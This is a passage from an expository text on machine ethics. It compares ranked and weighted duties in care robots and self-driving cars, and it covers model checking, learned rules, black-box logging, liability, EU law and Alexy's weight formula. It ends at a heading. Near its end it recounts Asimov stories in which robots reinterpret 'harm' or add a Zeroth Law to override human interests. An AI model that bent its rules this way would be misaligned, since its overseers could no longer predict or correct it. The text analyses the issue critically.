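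This assumption is reasonable for their robot because it uses floors, which can't produce circular verdicts. A similar robot that used tolerance bands could produce them, and might then stand still while somebody walked into danger. As a safeguard, Bremner and colleagues point to a monitor that detects violations of the assumptions while the robot is working and reacts to them.

They argue that three options are enough because the planner adds three. But in the rescue trials, the robot compared five options: the two objects and the three points on the human's path. A short argument covers any number of options. The program picks an option only if it beats each of the others in a direct comparison, so if the comparison respects the Laws for every pair, the choice does too. This argument takes a few lines instead of three days, but it assumes that the program compares all the pairs.

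### Right choices from wrong beliefs

The checker's proofs cover only what the robot chooses, given what it believes. Because the real world is so unpredictable, Bremner and colleagues try to prove only that the robot has good reasons for what it does, not that it will always act rightly.

Their own trials illustrate the difference. The robot misjudged how long its movements would take, so in some trials it reached the human from the side instead of meeting them on their path. It still stopped them, partly because it replanned every second. The proof would still be valid even though a person who turned a corner or walked faster than expected might have reached the danger.

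The checker also examined a translation of the robot's decision rules, not the Python program that ran on the robot, and it treated the rest of the software as a black box. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a checker that works directly on Python.

The property being checked can also be wrong. The paper defines a symbol to mean that one option is better than another. Under that definition, its printed formula for the First Law forbids the robot to choose an option that is safer for the human than the alternative. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the explanation next to it has the options the right way round and the robot would have failed the printed version at once. But if the robot had happened to satisfy a property with the same mistake, the check would have succeeded without establishing anything useful.

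### Do weights resist proof?

Bremner and colleagues had a practical reason to avoid weighted sums, because their checker has to list cases one by one. Other methods don't. Suppose a nursing home requires that the robot never choose an option that scores −2 on preventing harm when another scores 2. Call the weights *h* for preventing harm, *a* for autonomy and *g* for doing good. The safer option gains 4*h* on preventing harm. At worst it loses 4*a* on autonomy and 4*g* on doing good, since scores run only from −2 to 2. The requirement therefore holds in every possible case if

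*h* > *a* + *g*.

This one-line proof holds for any number of options and for fractional as well as whole-number scores. The weights 25, 5 and 1 pass, but equal weights fail because an option that scores −2 on harm and 2 on both other duties totals 2, while an option with the opposite scores totals −2.

A strict ranking that puts preventing harm first meets this requirement without any arithmetic. With weights, someone has to redo the calculation whenever a designer changes a weight. This gives ranking a modest advantage, but a ranking with floors loses it. If the designer decides that −2 is good enough on preventing harm, the ranked robot fails the requirement too.

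### A fault in a learned principle

There is more to check with model checking when the principle is learned. GenEth learned five clauses for the car that can take control from its driver. One makes an action preferable if it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, and another does so if it is at least 1 point better on preventing harm. Neither clause limits how much worse the action may be on anything else.

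The following check doesn't appear in the Andersons' paper, but anyone can repeat it with a pencil. In their sixth training case, the driver is about to hit a person and can't change lanes. Change one detail, so that the neighbouring lane is free and the car could avoid the person by swerving into it. With the Andersons' scores for everything else, the two actions are:

| Action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
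| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take control and swerve | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave the driver in control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Under the principle, taking control and leaving the driver in control are each preferable to the other, because taking control is 2 points better on preventing harm and leaving the driver in control is 2 points better on staying in lane.

In all six training cases, the two actions differ by 2 points on autonomy. If that difference stays fixed and the other four vary as widely as the Andersons' scale allows, from −2 to 2 for the lane and from −4 to 4 for collision, speed and harm, there are 3,645 combinations for the choice between taking control and leaving it. In 2,575 of them, or 71%, the principle prefers each action to the other. Many of these combinations would seldom or never occur on a road, so the figure doesn't show how often a real car would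 face this contradiction.

A defender could interpret a mutual preference as a tie. Anderson and Anderson describe GenEth's starting principle, which prefers every action to every other, as treating all actions as equally preferable. But then keeping its lane and saving a person would be equally preferable for the car, which the ethicist is unlikely to have intended.

The ties are also inconsistent. Compare three things the car could do itself, with equal scores on collision, autonomy and speed:

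| Action | Lane | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 0 | −2 |
| Swerve out of the lane | −1 | 2 |
| Brake in the lane | 0 | 1 |

Carrying on ties with swerving because one is better on the lane and the other on harm, and swerving ties with braking for the same reason. But braking beats carrying on. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can be used to put actions in order and find the best. If the actions are listed as carrying on, swerving and braking, a simple sorting program that compares neighbours would leave the list unchanged, with carrying on at the top.

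In none of the training cases does staying in lane conflict with preventing harm, so GenEth did not have to learn which matters more. A model checker could have found the gap in moments by checking that no two actions are each preferable to the other unless they are meant to tie. The ethicist could then add a seventh case in which the car rightly leaves its lane to save somebody. To fit that case, GenEth would have to tighten the clause about the lane, perhaps by requiring that the action is at most 1 point worse on preventing harm. The same conflict would remain between staying in lane and preventing a collision, so someone would have to run the check again after each new case.

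So an explicit principle for weighing duties can be checked. Dennis and Fisher hold that sets of ethical rules can be model-checked if their designers build them for it. They also warn that the program may contain errors and that the rules may misstate people's values. They note that the Andersons' later principle for an eldercare robot divides the possible cases into 13 regions.

This contradiction comes from combining clauses that were learned separately, not from weighing as such. Neither a strict ranking nor a weighted sum can contradict itself in this way, because a ranking decides between two options by the first duty on which they differ, and a weighted sum gives each option a single total.

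### Duties with a tolerance

Another way to verify a machine that weighs duties is to build the guarantee into its planning. Justin Svegliato, Samer Nashed and Shlomo Zilberstein did this in 2021 with a method that can represent Ross's prima facie duties. The designer sets a penalty for neglecting each duty in each situation, and a limit on the expected total. The planner looks for the policy that does the robot's task best within that limit. Any policy it returns meets the limit, as long as the planner's model of the world is accurate.

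The care robot ranks the duties together above the task, but it uses penalties to weigh them against each other. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for ignoring a refusal and 1 for a late reminder, and the tolerance is 2. The robot may give one or two reminders late in order to finish its round, but it may not override a refusal just to save time.

A guarantee about an expected total doesn't distinguish a small chance of serious neglect from a minor lapse, though. A 1 in 1,000 chance of neglecting a duty so badly that the penalty is 1,000 points adds 1 point to the expected total, the same as one late reminder. A home that doesn't want the two treated as equal needs a separate limit on the worst outcomes, which the planner can also enforce if somebody specifies it.

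### How far proof reaches into trained networks

Proof is much harder when a trained network weighs the duties. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the state of the field after a workshop of specialists. Several kinds of software can prove that a network meets a specification, and researchers compare them in a regular competition. Some of these tools use constraint solvers, which can also handle a weighted sum, in effect a network with a single unit.

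Such a proof could be valuable for a small network with meaningful inputs, like the one Guarini trained to judge acts of killing and allowing to die. A designer could use a solver to prove that a worse motive never turns an unacceptable act into an acceptable one, or to find a counterexample. People still couldn't interpret the connection strengths, but they would know something definite about how the network weighs motives.

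This approach is limited because the proofs become harder as the network grows and because some properties are hard to state. Farrell and colleagues mention "avoid collisions with pedestrians" and politely letting people pass where the local culture expects it as examples of properties that are difficult to define for a system that learns. The problem is severe for a language model that listens to the care robot's patient, because its input is a sequence of words and nobody can write down exactly which sequences amount to an informed refusal.

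Designers can avoid analysing the inside of the network by putting a verified filter around it. Farrell and colleagues describe shields, which restrict a reinforcement learner during and after training so that it provably follows stated safety rules. The network can use any weighing to choose among the actions the shield allows. This is the mixed design again, and the proof covers only the shield's limits, not the weighing within them.

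A shield that forbids the robot to leave a patient who has fallen still needs something to detect the fall, probably another network. Farrell and colleagues suggest writing down what each component assumes and what it guarantees in return, then verifying each one with the method that suits it best. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how to combine a proof about one component with test results for another into a single argument. If the proof assumes that the fall detector is always right, tests showing that it is right 98% of the time don't satisfy that assumption.

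Testing on physical hardware can reveal problems that simulation misses. One case study is a robot arm for catching debris in space, with 20 formal requirements. Its engineers used proofs, simulation and monitors that checked the robot's behavior as it ran, but trials on a physical test rig still exposed shortcomings in requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

A machine that learns can sometimes still be checked exhaustively. Dennis and Fisher point out that existing methods still apply if the machine stores its learned priorities as explicit rules. They imagine a machine that learns its users' values over time, rechecks itself against standard scenarios after each change, and raises an alarm if its new preferences conflict with ordinary ethical standards. Such checks might reveal that a care robot had learned from a busy ward never to call the night nurse, before anyone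 missed a vital dose.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the effort a proof required was a strong reason to keep a robot's decision rules simple, but AI has quickly changed this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

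The following month, Anthropic applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

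Nobody can read 180 million lines, but nobody has to if a trustworthy program checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified separately. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proofs that human overseers could follow, but with such a checker, overseers only have to understand what has been proved and on what assumptions.

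This weakens the practical case for ranking. Bremner and colleagues gave up their weighted sum partly because it had too many cases to check, and their ranked version still took days to check with three options. A general proof doesn't require listing every case, and if a model can write one with little effort, the designer no longer has to choose a decision method to suit the checking software. A proof about compiled code would also cover the program that runs on the robot, not just a translation of its rules.

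The libraries were easier to verify than a robot's ethics in one respect, because hardly anyone wants software to crash and so no one had to argue about the specification. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They apply to 239 specified entry points and to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of a particular kind of processor and operating system. A proof that the care robot's software never crashes would not show whether the robot should call the nurse.

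A programmer can also write assertions into the code, which are conditions that must be true whenever the program reaches them. The care robot's designer could assert that the chosen option never scores −2 on preventing harm when another option scores 2. A proof that no assertion fails would then cover this requirement too. This approach would work equally well for a ranking, a weighted sum or GenEth's clauses.

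Deciding which assertions to write still takes a lot of effort. A language model can suggest some, and could probably have found the conflict between staying in lane and saving a person. But if the same model writes the program, the assertions and the proof, one misunderstanding can affect all three. For example, a model that interprets "harm" as only physical injury may write a program that makes a robot ignore a patient's distress, write an assertion that the robot prevents harm, and prove that the program satisfies that assertion.

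## Audit and accountability: what a record shows and who answers for it

A proof covers everything a machine could do, while an audit starts from something it did. Suppose the care robot ranks preventing harm first and has a floor for harm scores. A patient refuses a vital tablet, the robot decides to remind her later, and by morning she is seriously ill. An auditor now has three questions:

- What did the robot do, and what did it believe at the time?
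- Given those beliefs, did it follow its rule?
- Was the rule right?

Three different faults could have led to the same reminder. If the floor was 0 and the robot wrongly classified the vital dose as minor, it still followed its rule. If the floor was 0 and the robot correctly classified the dose as vital, it should have notified a nurse, so the program has a bug. If the floor was −1, the rule called for a reminder, and whoever chose that floor is at fault.

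Ranking the duties doesn't help with the first question, because the answer depends on what the robot recorded. It helps a little with the second, because ranked duties are easier to check. With a floor of 0, an auditor only has to see which of the three harm scores reach it, and so could the patient's family. Checking a weighted sum requires nine scores and three weights, though the arithmetic takes only a minute. On the third question, a ranking makes the top priority easy to state and therefore to dispute, but it isn't evidence that the priority is right.

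### A flight recorder for robots

Without a record made at the time, nobody can reliably establish what information a robot was acting on. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The device would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

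*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned this proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The box can store what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors, how the motors actually moved, and what it decided. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect what the robot does. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Records of a missed dose, whose effects may take weeks to appear, are therefore more likely to be lost before anyone checks them than records of a collision, which people notice at once.

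The draft requires the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, but it doesn't require a record of the robot's decisions. Apart from times and a few technical details, every field in the operating records is optional, including the one for "robot decision code and reason". A box could therefore contain every required field and still not answer the auditor's three questions. Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. The kind the draft specifies can reveal accidental corruption, but someone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new one. Winfield and colleagues offered the draft for comment and expected to revise it.

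The walking robot that followed Asimov's Laws, whose decision rules Bremner and colleagues verified by model checking, logs much more. Each time it reconsiders what to do, it stores everyone's position, the options, each option's scores, its own beliefs, the rule it executed and the results of the comparisons, all with time stamps. Bremner and colleagues used the log of one rescue trial to reconstruct the robot's decision:

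1. It believed that the human was heading for the dangerous object.
2. It compared five options: going to the dangerous object, to a safe one, or to one of three points on the human's path.
3. Going to either object or to the last of the three points would have let the human come within 1.5 metres of the danger, so the First Law eliminated those options.
4. No human had given an order, so the Second Law didn't apply.
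5. Both remaining points were closer to the danger than the robot's own safety threshold, so the Third Law selected the one further away.

The position data also showed the robot's faulty timing, so an auditor could trace the error to the prediction rather than the choice. But Bremner and colleagues were reading the log of a robot they had built, and they didn't test whether outsiders could do the same. Their list of logged items also leaves out the thresholds, which an auditor would need in order to check the third and fifth steps.

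They describe their earlier, single-number version of the robot as much less transparent. That criticism is fair if the log contains only the total, but a log that lists every score and weight separately lets a reader see which of them determined the result.

Outsiders also need access to the log. Bremner and colleagues report that companies whose vehicles had data recorders let only their own experts see the data, and argue that the value of outside scrutiny outweighs any fear of liability. Charisi and colleagues expect manufacturers to treat a robot's method of reaching decisions as a trade secret, although lawyers and expert witnesses may need to understand it in court. For regulators, they suggest a standard format for writing a robot's ethical rules, and for users, a button that makes the robot explain its last action. But Winfield and colleagues note that a robot would break the one-way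 flow of data if it looked up its reasons in the black box.

### From a verdict back to its cases

GenEth, the program that learns clauses from ethicists' verdicts, can provide evidence about the rule as well as the decision. Anderson and Anderson explain that a person can trace a decision to the clause that settled it, then to the training cases that produced the clause, and then to the source of those cases. The program stores these connections in a database and displays them as a graph.

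Suppose the car takes control from a driver who is slightly over the speed limit, as GenEth's clause on speeding requires. That clause is based on only one training case, which concerns heavy speeding, so the auditor can see that no ethicist approved of taking control for slight speeding. The car followed its rule, but the program had extended the rule beyond the case that supported it.

A designer who ranks duties could keep a similar record of the cases or consultations that led to the order, but could also write the ranking without any such evidence. GenEth needs cases to learn a clause. Bremner and colleagues cite GenEth as proof that a system can learn its ethics from examples and remain transparent. According to Anderson and Anderson, GenEth can also show whether a disagreement between ethicists is about which features matter, how strongly they are present, or how much weight they deserve.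 The record goes back only as far as the ethicists' verdicts, however, so an auditor who doubts those verdicts needs other evidence.

### What each design has to log

A trained network's log can show an auditor what the network received and what it did, but it contains no rule that connects the two. The network may not have had anything as definite as a belief that the dose was vital. Unless somebody has written a rule for the network, the auditor has none to check it against, and even then can judge compliance only from its behaviour. Any reasons the network gives may be false.

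When there is no rule to check, the auditor's best substitute is to rerun the same network with one detail changed. If it notifies a nurse when the patient refuses politely but not when she shouts, the auditor has learned that her tone affects the decision. But this test requires the exact version of the network, which the supplier may have since replaced.

Each design therefore needs a different log. All of them should include the time, the inputs, the options and the decision, and they also need the following:

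| Design | What else the log needs |
| --- | --- |
| Strict ranking | The order, and the scores on each duty down to the one that decided |
| Ranking with floors | The same, and the floors |
| Weighted sum | Every score and every weight |
| Learned clauses | Every score, the clauses in force, and the cases behind them |
| Trained network | The exact version and settings, so that somebody can run it again |

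A strict ranking can have the shortest log, but storage is cheap, so this is a small advantage. Recording the inputs is harder. To find out whether the patient refused her tablet, an auditor may need a recording of the conversation. The draft standard has optional fields for sound clips and camera images, but a nursing home that used them would store recordings of its residents in their bedrooms. Charisi and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out how to protect the privacy of such data.

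### Who answers for the order

Even a complete log doesn't determine who has to answer for what happened. One argument for published rankings is that they do. It goes like this:

1. A robot can't pay compensation or face punishment, so a person or an organization has to answer for what it does.
2. A fixed rule settles in advance what the robot will do, given its beliefs.
3. Whoever sets the rule therefore makes the choice, even if they make it years earlier and never meet the patient.
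4. If they publish the rule under their own name, other people can object before anyone is hurt, and the rule's author can't later blame the robot.
5. So if the robot follows its rule and somebody is harmed, the person who set the rule has to answer for it.

The second and third steps depend on the rule being fixed, so they apply equally to published weights. The fourth step fails if the author publishes the order of the duties but not the floors, since nobody can object to a floor they don't know about.

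Bremner and colleagues' trials show how much a technical setting can matter. After the rescue with the 1.5-metre threshold, they added a low-ranking rule that favours places where the robot can wait longer for the human, and cut the threshold to 1 metre so that the rule would work in their small arena. Two points on the human's path were now far enough from the danger for both robots, so they tied under the three Laws and the choice depended on the new rule. The robot stopped the human much closer to the danger than before. With the old threshold, the choice would have been settled under the Third Law, before the new rule applied. A person accountable only for the order of the Laws would not be accountable for this change.

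It isn't always clear who chose a threshold. A manufacturer may supply a default that the nursing home never changes, and Charisi and colleagues warn that many users will leave defaults as they are. It seems fair for the manufacturer to answer for a default unless it has explained the consequences and the home has actively confirmed the setting. The log should therefore record who set each value and when.

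Responsibility can also shift while the robot is working. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that refuses an order must give reasons, and that a user who overrides the refusal must show that they have the authority to do so and agree to assume liability. Whether the user may override it depends on the reason:

| Why the machine refuses | May the user override it? |
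| --- | --- |
| It can't carry out the order | No |
| The order would endanger the user | Yes |
| The order would endanger other people nearby | No |
| The order would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The order is inefficient | In an emergency |

Letting users override a refusal that a machine makes on ethical or legal grounds is hard to accept. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, and a scammer's agreement to accept liability would do little for the victims. Slavkovik and colleagues require a structured dialogue before such an override, but they leave open what would settle that dialogue. They also want the machine to weigh the safety of the user, the surroundings and the machine itself according to the context. Their scheme for transferring liability therefore doesn't depend on a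 fixed ranking, though it needs a log of who overrode what.

### Sign-off and compliance

People may approve rules that they don't understand. The developers of the smart home that would not evacuate chose its rules themselves and did not foresee the result. A committee of residents would probably have done no better, and if it had approved the rules, the developers could have blamed it for the outcome.

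Approval should therefore shift responsibility only to people who understood what they were approving. Asking them to approve verdicts as well as rules would help. For example, the nursing home could show residents what the robot would do about a minor dose and a vital one at each possible floor, and let them choose. Charisi and colleagues similarly suggest that the robot explain what would happen in different situations while users set their preferences. Both approaches cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. For the rest, responsibility should stay with the developers, who are best placed to run a wider check.

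A manufacturer might also use compliance with a public ranking as an excuse. Rulebooks, the ranked rules that Censi and colleagues propose for self-driving cars, illustrate both this danger and an advantage of ranking. Under their proposal, regulators rather than engineers would set the priorities about safety and liability, and manufacturers would decide the rest.

Adding priorities to a rulebook never reverses a preference that it already implied, so it is possible to assign responsibility for individual preferences. In the example of the car with four paths past an obstacle, the shared rulebook already ranks path c above the longer path d, so the regulator answers for that preference. The rulebook doesn't rank path c against path b, so if the manufacturer adds a priority that settles this choice, the manufacturer answers for it. With a weighted sum, a manufacturer that adds a new term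 can reverse preferences that the regulator's weights implied.

Their collision test shows the danger. The car stayed in its lane because it gave priority to avoiding fault, even though swerving would have made the impact slower. After a real crash like this, the manufacturer could produce a log showing perfect compliance.

But the ranking was only one cause of the crash. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the vehicle in its lane was about 12 metres away and approaching at 1 metre per second. To make a collision unavoidable in the test, the researchers had limited the car's braking to 3.5 metres per second squared. At that limit, a car that brakes at once is still moving at about 4 metres per second when it hits the vehicle. With twice the braking, which most cars can manage on a dry road, it stops with about 4 metres to spare. In a real car, the manufacturer would choose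 the braking limit, and a published order of rules would not reveal it.

The law can treat compliance as a minimum so that manufacturers can't use it as an excuse. Charisi and colleagues describe a policy that Germany's transport ministry had announced by 2017. Cars would always have to choose property damage over injury to people and could not classify people by characteristics such as age or size, but the manufacturer would still be ultimately liable.

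### What standards and law require

In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and expert witnesses. It applies equally to machines that rank duties and machines that weigh them.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can trace how they operated. It doesn't prescribe how systems make decisions, and it has no general requirement to log the reason for each one. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that record-keeping is among the high-risk duties the EU has postponed. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they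 fall under EU product-safety law.

Systems already on the market are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the text of the amending law (Council of the European Union, 2026), a company that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

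Many robots count as machinery, so different rules apply to them. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk organization EUROGIP, explains that the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

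The Machinery Regulation already has its own logging requirement. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year in case the authorities ask for it. This comes closer than the AI Act's general logging duty to requiring a record of how a machine decided, but it covers only safety functions. It is not obvious that a program that decides when to remind a patient about a tablet performs one. Similarly, according to Orrick, a component that serves only convenience or performance is not a safety component under the amended AI Act unless its failure would endanger people.

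Road vehicles have had a standard for crash recorders, IEEE 1616, since 2004. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on, asking the driver to take over, or starting an emergency manoeuvre. The regulation doesn't require a log of the options the system compared. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorized company or other body to take responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

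Of all these rules, only Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving clearly favours a ranking. If some harm is unavoidable, the car's accident-avoidance system must prioritise protecting human life above all else. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. For everything below human life, the law requires only that the system consider how important the threatened interests are, which a manufacturer could do by ranking them or by weighing them.

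## Rationalization: can a stated reason be trusted?

A log can show which reason a machine gave for its verdict, but not whether that reason produced the verdict. Critics of weighing think it makes convenient reasons especially easy to find. Their argument goes like this:

1. Reasonable people can defend many different weightings of the same duties.
2. So for almost any act, some defensible weighting favours it.
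3. So someone who chose an act for another motive, such as convenience, can find a weighting that justifies it.
4. So a reason that someone gives after acting is poor evidence of why they acted, or that they were right.

The care robot's table for the minor dose supports this argument. In the table below, the weights are for preventing harm, respecting autonomy and doing good, in that order:

| Weights | Accept the refusal | Remind later | Notify a nurse | Verdict |
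| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 3, 1 | 4 | 3 | −4 | Accept |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Remind |
| 3, 1, 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | Notify |

None of these weightings is absurd. Suppose the home is short of nurses one night and the robot accepts the refusal. The manager can explain that the home gives autonomy triple weight. The next day an inspector visits, the robot calls a nurse about the same tablet, and the manager explains, with equally correct arithmetic, that preventing harm has triple weight.

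The word "almost" in the second step is needed because some actions don't come out best under any positive weights. If the robot could also nag the patient every five minutes, nagging would score 0 on preventing harm, −1 on autonomy and 0 on doing good. A single reminder is just as good on two duties and better on autonomy, so no positive weights favour nagging. No weights make a reminder the best response to the vital dose either. Its scores there are half those for accepting the refusal, and the scores for notifying a nurse are the opposite of those for accepting. Reminding therefore loses to accepting if accepting has a positive total, and to notifying if accepting has a negative total.

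The manager may believe both explanations. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, draw on research into self-serving bias and "motivated blindness", an unconscious failure to notice unethical behaviour. They therefore want independently justified principles that designers can use to judge the training data itself. Even if a machine has no interests of its own, it may learn verdicts that suited someone else's interests.

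### Specifying norms instead of balancing them

Bioethicists were debating this long before care robots existed. In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson objected that balancing lacks a rational method. If a doctor reports only that autonomy "weighs more" in this case, colleagues learn the verdict but get no reason they can examine.

Richardson proposed specifying norms instead. When two norms conflict, people rewrite at least one, adding details such as who, when and how, until the conflict disappears. The nursing home could replace "Respect refusals" with "Respect refusals by patients who understand the consequences, unless missing the dose would endanger their lives". The new rule settles what to do about a life-saving tablet, and it applies to every later patient, so the manager can't set it aside unnoticed on a busy night. The four-rule ranking that reproduced MedEthEx's verdicts used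 the same technique by splitting autonomy into a strong rule about fully autonomous refusals and a weak rule about all refusals.

But a home that wanted fewer calls could have written "unless missing the dose would kill them within an hour". Richardson judges a specification by whether it makes the whole set of norms fit together better and support one another. Critics reply that judging this fit can itself require balancing. They say balancing helps to determine the norm in Richardson's own example, where a person decides whether disposable nappies are acceptable despite their environmental effect.

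Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook made autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice the standard principles of bioethics, accept specification but keep balancing as well. To stop it from becoming arbitrary, they allow someone to override a norm only under these conditions:

- They can give better reasons for the norm they follow than for the one they override.
- Overriding it has a realistic chance of achieving its aim.
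- No morally preferable alternative is available.
- They infringe the norm as little as the aim allows.
- They minimize the bad effects of doing so.
- They treat everyone affected impartially.

These conditions would rule out the manager's change to the weights, because changing them for an inspector's visit isn't impartial. Calling a nurse about the minor dose is also hard to justify, since a reminder avoids the harm with less intrusion. But the conditions don't clearly settle whether to remind the patient or accept the refusal, because a reminder puts some pressure on the patient and accepting the refusal allows a slight harm.

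*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends the view that moral requirements are uncodifiable, meaning that nobody can fully state how moral properties depend on non-moral ones. If that is right, any list of specified norms will eventually handle some case badly. The same would be true of a fixed set of weights, because it is also a finite attempt to state what matters.

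### Alexy's weight formula

German constitutional lawyers have a similar dispute about judges who weigh one right against another. In *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality*, Alexy (2003) answers two objections from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The first is that weighing removes the strict priority of rights over policy goals, so that a "fire wall" collapses. Habermas says judges have no rational standards for weighing, so they do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". The second is that a judgement reached by weighing can reflect a community's values more or less adequately, but can't be right or wrong.

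Alexy replies that weighing has a structure that people can argue about. The more a decision interferes with one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. A court can therefore grade the interference as light, moderate or serious, grade the damage the competing principle would suffer if the state did not interfere, and compare the two.

Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, expresses the comparison as a formula:

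W = I₁ / I₂

Here I₁ is the interference with the first principle, and I₂ is the damage to the second if the interference doesn't happen. Each is scored 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. If W is above 1, the first principle wins, and if it is below 1, the second does. If W is exactly 1, the result is a stalemate, and the decision is left to someone's discretion.

Alexy's main example concerns the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, so I₁ is 4. "Born Murderer" was one of a series of silly mock birth names, and the court judged the injury to the officer moderate at most. That gives 4/2 = 2, so free expression took precedence. Calling him a "cripple"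 was a serious injury, which gives 4/4 = 1, and the court let the damages for that word stand.

The full formula adds two more factors on each side:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

A is the principle's weight in the abstract. For example, life matters more than a general freedom to act. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, which can be 1, ½ or ¼.

Alexy applies this to a decision that upheld Germany's ban on cannabis. The court did not grade the ban's interference with liberty, so Alexy works it out from the verdict. The abstract weights are equal and cancel out. The interference with liberty is certain, so R₁ is 1, but the court considered it only plausible that the ban was needed, so R₂ is ½. Even if the danger to public health was serious, which scores 4, the bottom of the fraction is 4 × ½ = 2. The ban was constitutional only if W was no more than 1, so the interference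 with liberty can't have been more than moderate, which scores 2.

A rationalizer also works from the verdict to the number that justifies it, and the formula can't prevent this. But it does expose what the verdict commits the court to, so lawyers in the next case can ask why a similar interference should now count as serious.

Other legal scholars object that nothing justifies the numbers 1, 2 and 4. Their spacing doesn't affect who wins in the short formula, because the larger number always wins, but it can in the full formula. If the three grades counted as 1, 2 and 3, a moderate interference in the cannabis case would give 2 / (3 × ½) = 1⅓, and the ban would be unconstitutional. Alexy says the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument whose real premises are judgements. A court can take that view, but a robot that used the formula would need actual numbers, and whoever chose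 their spacing would be deciding the outcome of some cases.

In *Robert Alexy's balancing*, Peixoto examines the powers this method gives judges. They find the principles to be weighed, assign the weights, and decide what the legal text means. Judges who apply rules without weighing also decide what the text means.

### Bending a ranked rule

Alexy's example of rule-following is a chain of definitions from German criminal law. Murder carries life imprisonment, killing treacherously is murder, and exploiting a victim's defencelessness is treacherous. Someone who kills a sleeping person exploits that person's defencelessness, and so must go to prison for life. The conclusion follows by logic, but each link is a judgement about what a word covers. Alexy argues that weighing is no different from rule-following in this respect.

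General words in rules have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, a feature the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture". A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. In unclear cases, whoever applies the rule has to make a choice.

The care robot's manager can exploit that choice. A strict ranking that puts preventing harm first makes the robot notify a nurse about the minor dose. But if the manager decides that missing this tablet causes slight discomfort and no real harm, accepting the refusal scores 0 on preventing harm instead of −1, and notifying a nurse scores 0 instead of 1 because there is no harm to prevent. All three options now tie on preventing harm, so the robot chooses by autonomy and accepts the refusal. The manager can still truthfully tell the inspector that preventing harm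 comes first.

With equal weights, the same redescription has a smaller effect. Accepting and reminding each total 1, and notifying totals −1, so the robot no longer prefers reminding to accepting. A ranking is more vulnerable to redescription here because the choice depends entirely on the top score. But a manager who can change the weights for each patient doesn't need to redescribe anything.

Asimov built several plots on this weakness. In *Liar!* (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. In *…That Thou Art Mindful of Him* (1974), two robots work out which humans most deserve their obedience and conclude that they themselves are the worthiest humans. The robots in *Robots and Empire* (1985) derive a Zeroth Law, which forbids harm to humanity as a whole and ranks above the First Law. One of them then lets Earth slowly become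 uninhabitable because it believes this will drive people to settle other planets.

The original three Laws keep their order in all these stories, and the verdicts change because a robot stretches the meaning of a word or adds a new rule above them. The Zeroth Law also brings back weighing, because a robot can only judge what is good for humanity by weighing some people's losses against other people's gains.

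### Fixing the weights and testing the reasons

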